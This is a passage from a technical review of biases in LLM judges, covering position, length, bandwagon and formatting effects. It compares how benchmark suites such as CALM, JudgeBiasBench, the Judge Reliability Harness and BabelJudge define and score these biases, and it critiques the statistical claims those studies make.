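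The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, to check whether the flips are more than noise. Chance flips should be about equally common both ways, so a large surplus of right-to-wrong flips is evidence of bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo's surplus of 969 is far too large to be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's surplus is only 93, or 2.5% of the verdicts it first got right, but is still significant. Skywork V2's surplus of 45 is not significant (*p* = 0.056).

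However, the surplus may understate the bias. A reward model always returns the same score for the same text, so none of Skywork V2's flips come from random variation between runs. Yet the edits turned 243 of its 510 wrong verdicts into right ones. Some rewrites may have made the worse answer less attractive, and the filter favored such items because it kept only pairs that Gemini judged correctly after the edit. A strong judge's sensitivity to the cues therefore probably lies somewhere between its surplus and its BSR. Narrowing that range would require harmless rewrites as a control.

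Reward models also provide evidence that doesn't depend on flips. In all seven, the average score gap between the better and worse answers shrank once the cue was added. Skywork V2's gap fell only from 9.15 to 8.54, but Llama 3.1 RM's fell from 1.44 to 0.92.

### Bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges to resist the same twelve biases. They started with ordinary preference pairs from another dataset. For the superficial quality and diversity biases, they had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contain a subtle mistake and prominently display a chosen cue. For the other biases, they changed the prompt or the order, as in the benchmark.

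GPT-4o also checked its own work and discarded 11.9% of the items. When Qwen3-235B repeated the check, the two models agreed on 83.7% of the items, and the paper presents this as a sign that the choice of checker matters little. But if Qwen also discarded about 12%, two models discarding items at random at that rate would agree on 79%, so the agreement is weak.

Generative judges first learn to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning from 100 examples per bias. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce several verdicts for each prompt. A correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, with half a point deducted for a faulty format. The training makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely.

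A discriminative judge learns from a contrastive loss, which compares the score of the better answer (*s*⁺) with the scores of the ordinary bad answer (*s*⁻) and of the bad answers with cues (*s̃*ᵢ):

Loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + exp(*s*⁻/τ) + Σ exp(*s̃*ᵢ/τ)) ]

The loss is small only if the better answer outscores all the others. The constant τ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much a given difference in scores affects the loss.

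The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. The last column is the average over four general benchmarks for judges: RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench.

| Training | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy with cue | BSR | JudgeBench | Four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative* | | | | | |
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 52.6 |
| Same method, no bias data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 64.3 |
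| With OffsetBias data | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 62.4 |
| *Discriminative* | | | | | |
| Ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| With OffsetBias data | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 | 73.0 |

Compared with similar training on ordinary data, bias-aware training cut the BSR by about half in the generative judge and by almost two thirds in the discriminative one. The data mattered more than the loss function. Adding the biased answers while keeping an ordinary pairwise loss reduced the discriminative judge's BSR from 33.3% to 14.4%.

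The losses are modest. Accuracy fell by one to two points on unedited items and by three to four on JudgeBench. The average over the four general benchmarks fell by two points for the generative judge and did not fall for the discriminative one. Too much biased data does more harm. When the generative judge trained on as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, its BSR was no lower than when it trained on a quarter as many biased pairs, and its agreement with the labels in RMB fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

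The comparison with OffsetBias is somewhat unfair, because the bias-aware judges were trained on the same twelve cues that the benchmark tests. The results don't show whether these judges would also resist other cues.

The bias-aware judges are more accurate with the misleading cue than without it, by about five points in both versions of Qwen. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The filter may explain part of the difference, since Gemini had already judged the edited pairs correctly. But these judges may also have learned that a polished, confident or flattering answer is usually wrong, because GPT-4o added such features only to the bad answers in their training data. Such a judge would score well on JudgeBiasBench but penalize good answers that happen to be polished. Putting the same cues on the better answer would reveal this, as it did for citations in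 the re-run of CALM.

### Cheaper remedies

Most users of LLM judges cannot retrain them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tests remedies that only change the prompt or add queries. It measures how often five judges match human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. A position swap queries the judge with the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The combined remedy adds step-by-step reasoning and a list of five scored criteria to the swap. The table shows agreement with the human labels in percent.

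| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
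| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined remedy helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash most, and only these two judges had gains that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The list of criteria alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about two points. Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice because it did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark and needs only one query.

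Swapping positions helped on MT-Bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar. The way the study scores ties explains much of this difference. Human raters called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while most judges did so for only 3 or 4% under the plain prompt, so the extra ties from swapping often matched the human label. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so a tie always counts as wrong. A user who needs a winner could settle such ties with another query.

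None of the remedies removed the preference for attractive formatting, which was the strongest bias in the study. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. With the plain prompt, it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning reduced it to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and Soumik was one of the two people. Still, Zhou and colleagues also found that beauty was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst bias.

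The remedies often made length bias worse. When one answer was a padded version of the other, the combined remedy raised the preference for the longer answer in four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from almost neutral (−0.04) to 0.28, and Claude Sonnet 4 from a slight preference for the shorter answer (−0.12) to 0.14. Both the reasoning and the list of criteria, which includes completeness, might encourage a judge to reward detail.

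Other methods correct a judge's verdicts without changing the judge itself. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) trains a separate model to detect bias in a verdict and send feedback, after which the judge reconsiders. Across eight judges and four biases, the 8-billion-parameter version of this model raised accuracy by an average of 18.5%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) requires no training. It uses cases where the judge and human raters agree to estimate how strongly each bias shifts the judge's decisions, then subtracts the estimated effect by regression. This method needs a set of human verdicts, and any errors in its estimates carry over into the correction.

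## Tests of repeatability and of response to real errors

In most CALM and JudgeBiasBench tests, a judge scores well if it keeps its verdict when a cue appears, so it can pass without reading the answers. For example, if the better answer comes first in half of 100 pairs, a judge that always answers "A" will keep its verdict on every pair when a cue appears but choose the better answer in only 50.

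| Test | Always "A" | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent twice (CR) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claimed majority added (RR) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Excess (CR minus RR) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BSR for the claimed majority | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Answers swapped: judge picks the same answer | 0% | 100% |
| Better answer damaged until it is the worse one: verdict changes | 0% | 100% |

The BSR is 0% because the judge is right about 50 pairs at first and stays right about all of them. Accuracy reveals the judge's flaw only if the order of the answers is balanced, which it isn't in CALM's released data. Swapping the answers also reveals the flaw, but that test can't be used when a judge scores single answers. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 will pass any test of whether a cue changes its score.

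Testers can close this gap with an edit that should change the verdict. If they swap the numbers in the correct answer "3.8 is larger than 3.11", the score should fall, but a judge that always gives a 7 will still give a 7. Some benchmarks deliberately leave out such edits. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares verdicts under two wordings of the same instruction, so a judge that is wrong about every item gets the top score if its verdicts are the same under both wordings.

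### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a pair of scores for this purpose. For an item *x*, an edit *T* and a judge *J*,

invariance = P[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

sensitivity = P[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], over edits that change the correct verdict

Neither an invariance score nor a sensitivity score means much without the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score doesn't distinguish them.

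The researchers measured both scores for seven judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim firmer, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited, and a majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict.

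On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict and after 5.5% of harmless edits. They detected 45% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21% of deleted hedges. The rate for harmless edits is low partly because the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after such edits. A looser cut-off would catch more overclaiming but cause more false alarms. The edits are also subtle and concern only one kind of fault, so a judge that misses a deleted "may" might still catch an arithmetic error.

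*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tests judges for repeatability and for their response to both harmless edits and edits that introduce a fault. When three judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, Gemma 3 4B was the most consistent. With edits written by Kimi K3, it changed 0.1% of its scores on repetition and 2.4% after harmless edits, but lowered its score after only 53% of the edits that introduced a fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 4% of its scores on repetition and 12% after harmless edits, and caught 69% of the faults. It may have caught some of them by chance, since any drop in score counted and its scores vary more. The gap was much larger on maths answers, which the judges could only pass or fail, with Gemma catching 9% of the faults and DeepSeek 68%.

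In pairwise comparison, MAWILE doesn't use edits that introduce faults. If one answer is far better than the other, it may still be better after a fault is added to it, so a judge would be right to keep its verdict.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a free tool from the research organisation RAND, avoids this problem by testing judges that grade one answer at a time. Its label flip test rewrites a response to reverse its correct label, for example by making it clearly break the grading criteria, while keeping the topic and structure. The other edits should not change the grade. Three change only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces or indenting lines. Another paraphrases the response, and two make it longer or shorter with the same content. The harness also sends the judge unchanged duplicates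 to measure random variation.

In the published experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote the responses and most of the edits. Gemini 3 Pro then checked that each edited response had the intended label. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini did the check instead, so it approved its own work. A person could then accept, change or reject each item.

Four judges graded items from FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety), HarmBench (harmful content), PERSUADE (school essays, graded from 1 to 6) and AgentHarm (records of models carrying out multi-step harmful tasks). Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge on AgentHarm. The table shows how often each judge gave the intended grade, in percent. The figures in the last column follow from the published averages and ranges.

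| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm | Label flip only, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 90.6 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 62.3 | 48.4 | 90.6 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 37.3 | 81.3 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 62.3 | 53.2 | 81.3 | 30 |

Dev and colleagues say Llama 4 Maverick tends to be the most reliable judge, at a fraction of the others' cost. Yet it got only half of the FORTRESS label flips right. The average doesn't show this because seven of the eight FORTRESS tests keep the original label. If all ten original responses deserved the same label, a judge that always returned that label would average 87.5%, more than any of the four judges.

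With about ten items per test, one item moves a score by about ten points, so even the gap between 70% and 30% on the label flip could be chance. A low score may also mean that the rewrite failed to reverse the label, which can easily happen. For the AgentHarm items, GPT-4o had to insert violations into 16 records, but its safety training interfered so often that human reviewers changed 14 of them. On the corrected records, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations and the other judges missed two each.

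Dev and colleagues also conclude that formatting changes do more damage than changes of wording. The averages across the four judges, in percent, don't bear this out:

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (duplicates) | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Layout, three versions | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
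| Shorter | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Label flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |

Every score measures agreement with a target label, not with the judge's own earlier grade. On PERSUADE, judges matched the target for only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so the low scores after layout changes don't show that layout mattered. The judges were probably just bad at matching the exact grade on a six-point scale. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion better, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered scores more than layout changes did.

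### BabelJudge

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses damaging edits in pairwise comparison. The judge compares a good reference answer with a damaged copy of it. The original should win, so nobody has to label the pair.

Simple rules damage the answers, without a language model. They cut sentences from the end, shuffle the sentences, change numbers by a random amount, remove capitalized words and other likely names, or repeat sentences at the end. Repetition makes an answer longer and worse without adding detail, so a judge that prefers the padded copy can't be rewarding extra detail. This makes it a cleaner test of length bias than CALM's padding by GPT-4-Turbo. But the formula as printed adds only one sentence at each of the two severity levels, so the test is mild.

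KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten reference answers in each of four languages. It made five edits to each answer at two severities and tested both orders, which gave 200 verdicts per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Prefers padded copy | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
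| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy (*a*) with consistency across orders (*c*), then applies penalties for position and length bias:

(0.6*a* + 0.4*c*) × (1 − 0.8|Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 max(0, 2*v* − 1))

Here Δ is how much more often the original wins when it comes first than when it comes second, and *v* is the share of padded copies that the judge prefers. A judge that always answers "A" has *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0, Δ = 1 and *v* = 0.5, so it scores 0.06. A judge that picks at random scores 0.5, not far below the result for Swahili.

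Swahili was clearly the weakest language, but the paper overstates the problem. It puts the gap to Hindi at 23 points and argues that accuracy understates it. In the paper's own table, the gap is 16 points in reliability and a larger 17.5 in accuracy. KC also compares the judge's Swahili verdicts to coin flips and says that order mattered more than quality. If the judge declared no ties, the published rates imply that it chose the original in both orders for 40 of 100 pairs and the damaged copy in both orders for 8. A coin would give about 25 of each. In the remaining 52 pairs, the judge favored the first answer 22 times and the second 30 times, which is not a strong preference for either position.

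The finding that padding works better in Hindi than in English rests on 10 of 40 verdicts in Hindi and 3 of 40 in English, all from ten reference answers per language. The rules may also not work equally well in every language. Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, and KC doesn't explain how the rule finds names without them. If it found none, it would leave the answer unchanged, and the judge would be comparing two identical answers.

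Other judges have problems across languages too. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models on tasks in 25 languages and found that they struggled to judge consistently from one language to another.

### "Reliability without Validity"

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is a much larger study, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. It uses human preferences from MT-Bench, answer pairs from JudgeBench (the source of JudgeBench-Pro) in which one answer is objectively correct, and chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench. All judges ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning turned off or limited in the models that have it.

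They measured agreement with the labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In this formula, *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A judge that always answers "A" matches half of the labels in a balanced set, no more than expected by chance, so its κ is 0.

The paper's headline result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds κ by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has 85% agreement but a κ of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which is expected in about one third of cases. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.77. The more likely cause is ties, which the raw figure leaves out and κ apparently includes. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, their agreement figure for GPT-4 fell from 85% to 66%, which would give a κ of about 0.5 at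 the same chance rate.

To measure repeatability, the researchers sent each prompt three to five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for chance-level agreement. They also counted the verdicts that flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer, and length bias as the correlation between the verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers.

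All 21 length correlations are below 0.011, and Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become much less of a concern. But these correlations are suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor that uses only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matches 67% of MT-Bench's human votes. Judges that agree with those votes should therefore show some correlation with length even if they are unbiased. Tests on pairs of unaltered answers also can't replace padding tests. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the padding still swayed the LLM judges of 2026.

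### Position flips on harder items

The repeatability test covers 17 of the judges. The median share of verdicts that flipped after a swap was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. The table's figures for repeatability and position bias are from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 64.5% |
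| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 66.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 86.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B flipped more than three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. According to the paper's text, the flip rate rose by at least half for seven judges, but its table shows ten. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

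Norman and colleagues suggest that some recent models are more stable on hard items, but JudgeBench wasn't hard for these two, which both got more than 95% of it right. The judges with the most flips got about two thirds right, so flips probably depend on how hard an item is for each judge. JudgeBench also has correct answers, whereas MT-Bench records preferences and allows ties. Comparing easy and hard items within one benchmark would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of these differences.

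### Do the data support the title?

Norman and colleagues use "reliability without validity" to describe a judge that gives almost the same verdicts every time but bases many of them on the wrong thing, in this case the order of the answers. They look for judges with repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10, and find two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, the position bias figures don't fit their definition. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, flips on 19 of them, always in favor of the first answer, and declares no ties. It gives 119 of its 200 verdicts to the first answer, a share of 0.595, so its bias is 0.095 (the excess over 0.5). Qwen's reported bias is twice that. The calculation may treat ties differently or leave out a division by two. If the division was left out, neither judge's corrected bias would exceed 0.10.

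Repeatability doesn't guarantee validity. On JudgeBench, Qwen's repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.979, yet 37% of its verdicts flipped after a swap and its κ was only 0.29.

The data don't support a figure caption's stronger claim that "the most reproducible judges are among the least valid". Eight judges had a repeatability above 0.95 on MT-Bench, and six of those had a position bias below 0.06, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. The least repeatable judge, MiniMax M2.7, flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, nearly as often as Qwen, but its position bias was only 0.02 because its flips went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. A low position bias therefore doesn't guarantee stable verdicts.

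## How the suites' definitions and scores compare

The suites described so far differ in where their items come from, who edits them and what their scores count.

| Suite | Biases | Source of items | Who writes the edits | Label for the better answer | Score | Judges tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBBLEr | 6 | Models' answers to 50 questions | Fixed sentences | No | Share of biased verdicts, against a random threshold | 16 generative |
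| EvalBiasBench | 6 | 80 pairs, chosen or written for the test | The researchers | Yes | Accuracy | Generative and reward models |
| CALM | 12 | Preference pairs, maths, science and general questions | GPT-4-Turbo or fixed sentences | For the pairs | Mainly RR, read alongside CR | 6 generative |
| CALM re-run | 9 | CALM's pairs | As in CALM, with new citations and padding | Yes | Excess | 7 generative, 8 TDMs |
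| BiasScope | 14 to 48 found per judge | RewardBench and JudgeBench | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | Rise in error rate | 7 small generative |
| JudgeBiasBench | 12 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Gemini 2.0 Flash or fixed phrases | Yes | BSR | 11 generative, 7 discriminative |
| Judge Reliability Harness | None by name | Four datasets, single answers | Mostly GPT-4o mini | Intended grade instead | Share of intended grades | 5 generative |
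| BabelJudge | 2 | 10 reference answers in each of 4 languages | Simple rules | Yes, the undamaged one | Accuracy and consistency, with penalties for bias | 1 generative |

The number of biases a suite lists is a poor guide to what it covers. CALM and JudgeBiasBench each list twelve, but they share only position, length, bandwagon, authority, sentiment and identity, which JudgeBiasBench splits into gender and race. In a table of earlier work, Zhou and colleagues, who made JudgeBiasBench, mark CALM as having no test of identity bias, although Ye and colleagues tested six identities in CALM.

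### One name, several tests

Tests with the same name can differ a lot between suites, as these four biases show. Each cell gives the cue, followed by what counts as biased.

| Bias | CoBBLEr | CALM | CALM re-run | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 85% prefer each answer in turn; the judge follows both times | 60 to 90% prefer one answer, the worse one in the published example; any flip | 60 to 90% prefer the worse answer; flips beyond chance | Most people prefer the worse answer; a right verdict turns wrong |
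| Distraction | A remark about each answer's author in turn; the judge follows both times, or gives far fewer valid replies | A remark about each assistant in turn; any flip | As in CALM; flips beyond chance | Not tested |
| Compassion fade | The models' real names; order scores differ from those with aliases | Model names, not specified; any flip | A strong model's name on the worse answer, a weak one's on the better; flips beyond chance | Not tested |
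| Length | No edit; the judge picks the longer answer more than half the time | Padding on the worse answer; any flip | Padding on each answer in turn; flips beyond chance | A longer worse answer and a plainer better one; a right verdict turns wrong |

The bandwagon tests are similar, but they can give different results for the same judge. Suppose a judge distrusts majorities and moves away from whichever answer the prompt says most people prefer. CoBBLEr would report no bias, because the judge never follows the stated majority. CALM and its re-run would report bias, because the judge's verdicts change. JudgeBiasBench would report no bias, because its stated majority always backs the worse answer, so moving away from that answer is never a mistake.

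In its compassion-fade test, CoBBLEr labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, so the name is a real clue to quality, whereas Lukassen and colleagues attach false names in theirs.

CoBBLEr's length test does not change the answers, while JudgeBiasBench changes them most. For length and the other six biases of superficial quality, JudgeBiasBench has Gemini 2.0 Flash edit both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and reducing it in the better one. The resulting contrast between the answers is probably larger than in CALM, where only one answer changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the same generic padding for every item. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

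All four suites in the table tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CoBBLEr and CALM call ChatGPT. CALM's figures are CR minus RR, calculated from its published rates.

| Bias | CoBBLEr score | CALM excess | Re-run excess | JudgeBiasBench BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 43.6% |
| Distraction | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.04 | – |
| Length (worse answer padded) | 0.63 (no padding) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 66.0% |

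In CoBBLEr, the bandwagon effect is 14 times as large as the distraction effect, but in CALM the two are nearly equal. The length effect is less than half as large as the bandwagon effect in CALM, but 1.5 times as large in JudgeBiasBench. The model's version and settings also varied, so the tests aren't the only cause of these differences. Still, a developer deciding which bias to fix first would choose differently depending on the suite.

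Reusing a suite's data doesn't guarantee the same test either. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) takes its edited answers from CALM but chooses independently which answer gets the edit. With fake citations, Clef Flash and three other TDMs kept between 72% and 82% of their verdicts. In the re-run, Clef Flash kept 88% with the citation on the worse answer and 92% with it on the better one. The re-run replaced CALM's mixed-up citations, which may explain the gap.

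### The same verdicts under each score

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the better answer in 80. When the tester sends the same prompts again, 8 verdicts flip. When the tester then adds a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer, 20 correct verdicts become wrong and 2 wrong ones become correct.

| Question | Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
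| How many verdicts survive the sentence? | RR | (100 − 20 − 2) / 100 | 0.78 |
| How many survive a plain repetition? | CR | (100 − 8) / 100 | 0.92 |
| How many flips go beyond those of repetition? | Excess | 0.92 − 0.78 | 0.14 |
| How often is the judge right without the sentence? | Accuracy | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| How often is it right with the sentence? | Accuracy with the cue | (80 − 20 + 2) / 100 | 0.62 |
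| How many of its right verdicts does it give up? | BSR | 20 / 80 | 25% |

RR and the excess don't depend on the direction of a flip. If the sentence had changed only 2 correct verdicts to wrong and all 20 wrong verdicts to correct, RR would still be 0.78 and the excess 0.14. But accuracy would have risen to 0.98, and the BSR would be 2.5%.

Chance accounts for about 5 of the BSR's 25 percentage points if half of the 8 flips on repetition turn right verdicts wrong. The excess omits chance flips but slightly understates the sentence's effect. If chance and the sentence act independently, the sentence changed about 17% of the verdicts, or 0.14 / (2 × 0.92 − 1). Lukassen and colleagues chose not to report this corrected figure because independence is doubtful and the division magnifies the noise from inconsistent judges.

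CoBBLEr's bandwagon score requires another set of prompts, in which the majority favors the better answer, but the existing verdicts narrow its range. With the sentence, the judge picked the worse answer in 38 pairs, having switched to it in 20 and preferred it all along in 18. If we ignore chance and assume that the sentence in the other prompts never pushes the judge away from the answer it names, the 20 pairs would count as biased, because the judge would return to the better answer once the majority backed it. The 18 would count only if the majority also made the judge switch to the better answer. The score would lie between 0.20 and 0.38, so this judge could fall on either side of the 0.25 threshold.

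The choice of score can also change which of two real judges looks better. Zhou and colleagues publish the number of flips in each direction, which is enough to calculate an RR for JudgeBiasBench too.

| Judge | BSR | RR | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 0.850 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 0.852 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 0.711 | 10.4 |
| JudgeLM | 31.6% | 0.769 | 10.7 |
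| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 0.732 | 21.5 |

Of the last three judges, Qwen2.5-7B is the least biased by the BSR but the least robust by RR. The edits turned 416 of its wrong verdicts into right ones, compared with 118 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These corrections lower RR but don't count towards the BSR. The fall in accuracy subtracts them from the verdicts that changed from right to wrong. That fall is almost equal for Qwen2.5-7B and JudgeLM, and twice as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

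### GPT-4 and the invented majority

GPT-4 scored 0.0 on CoBBLEr's bandwagon test, which suggests that a claimed majority never influenced its verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo had an RR of 0.638 on CALM's bandwagon test, so it changed 36% of its verdicts. Both results can be correct, although they appear to conflict.

The models, items and prompts all differ. The GPT-4 version that scored 0.214 in Sumita and colleagues' variant of CoBBLEr's test was probably GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. CoBBLEr gives the judge a human reference answer and often pairs a strong model with a very weak one. CALM's preference pairs have no reference answer, and repetition alone accounts for 14 of GPT-4-Turbo's 36 points.

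CoBBLEr also counts only verdicts that follow the majority, while RR counts changes in either direction, so the two measures can give very different results. In the re-run, GPT-4o changed 8% of its verdicts after the majority sentence was added, but its share of verdicts for the answer that the sentence favored did not rise, because roughly as many verdicts moved away from the majority as towards it. CALM's published RR for GPT-4-Turbo doesn't show which way its verdicts moved.

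Finally, GPT-4's score of 0, far below the random threshold of 0.25, may itself be an effect of the sentence. A judge unaffected by the sentence would be certain to score 0 only if its verdicts were fully consistent. GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts in 23% of pairs in the order test by Koo and colleagues, and some such contradictions should match the sentence both times by chance. If half of them did, GPT-4 would have scored about 0.11 even if the sentence had no effect.

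A score of 0.0 over thousands of pairs therefore suggests that GPT-4 avoided the answer the sentence favored. The evidence is indirect, because the number of chance matches depends on how the test combined the sentence with the order of the answers. If GPT-4 did avoid the majority's choice, CALM would count that behavior as a bias.

### Closely matched answers

The choice of pairs matters because judges flip most often when two answers are nearly equal. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each text *i* a strength θᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

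P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When the strengths are equal, the probability is 0.5, so the model predicts flips. When they differ by 3, the probability is 0.95, and a flip is probably a mistake.

To test this, Brocai and Becker used texts whose differences in quality were known from human ratings. These were 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. Six small LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. For four of them, the table gives the share of passage pairs on which the judge picked the same text both times. "Close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ratings. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking.

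| Judge | All pairs | Close | Far | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.830 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.676 |

All six judges were more consistent on pairs that were far apart, for both essays and passages. Gemma 3 4B gave contradictory verdicts on 78% of the passage pairs but still ranked the passages almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano. The contradictory verdicts amount to ties. The remaining verdicts, mostly on pairs that were further apart, were enough to recover much of the ranking.

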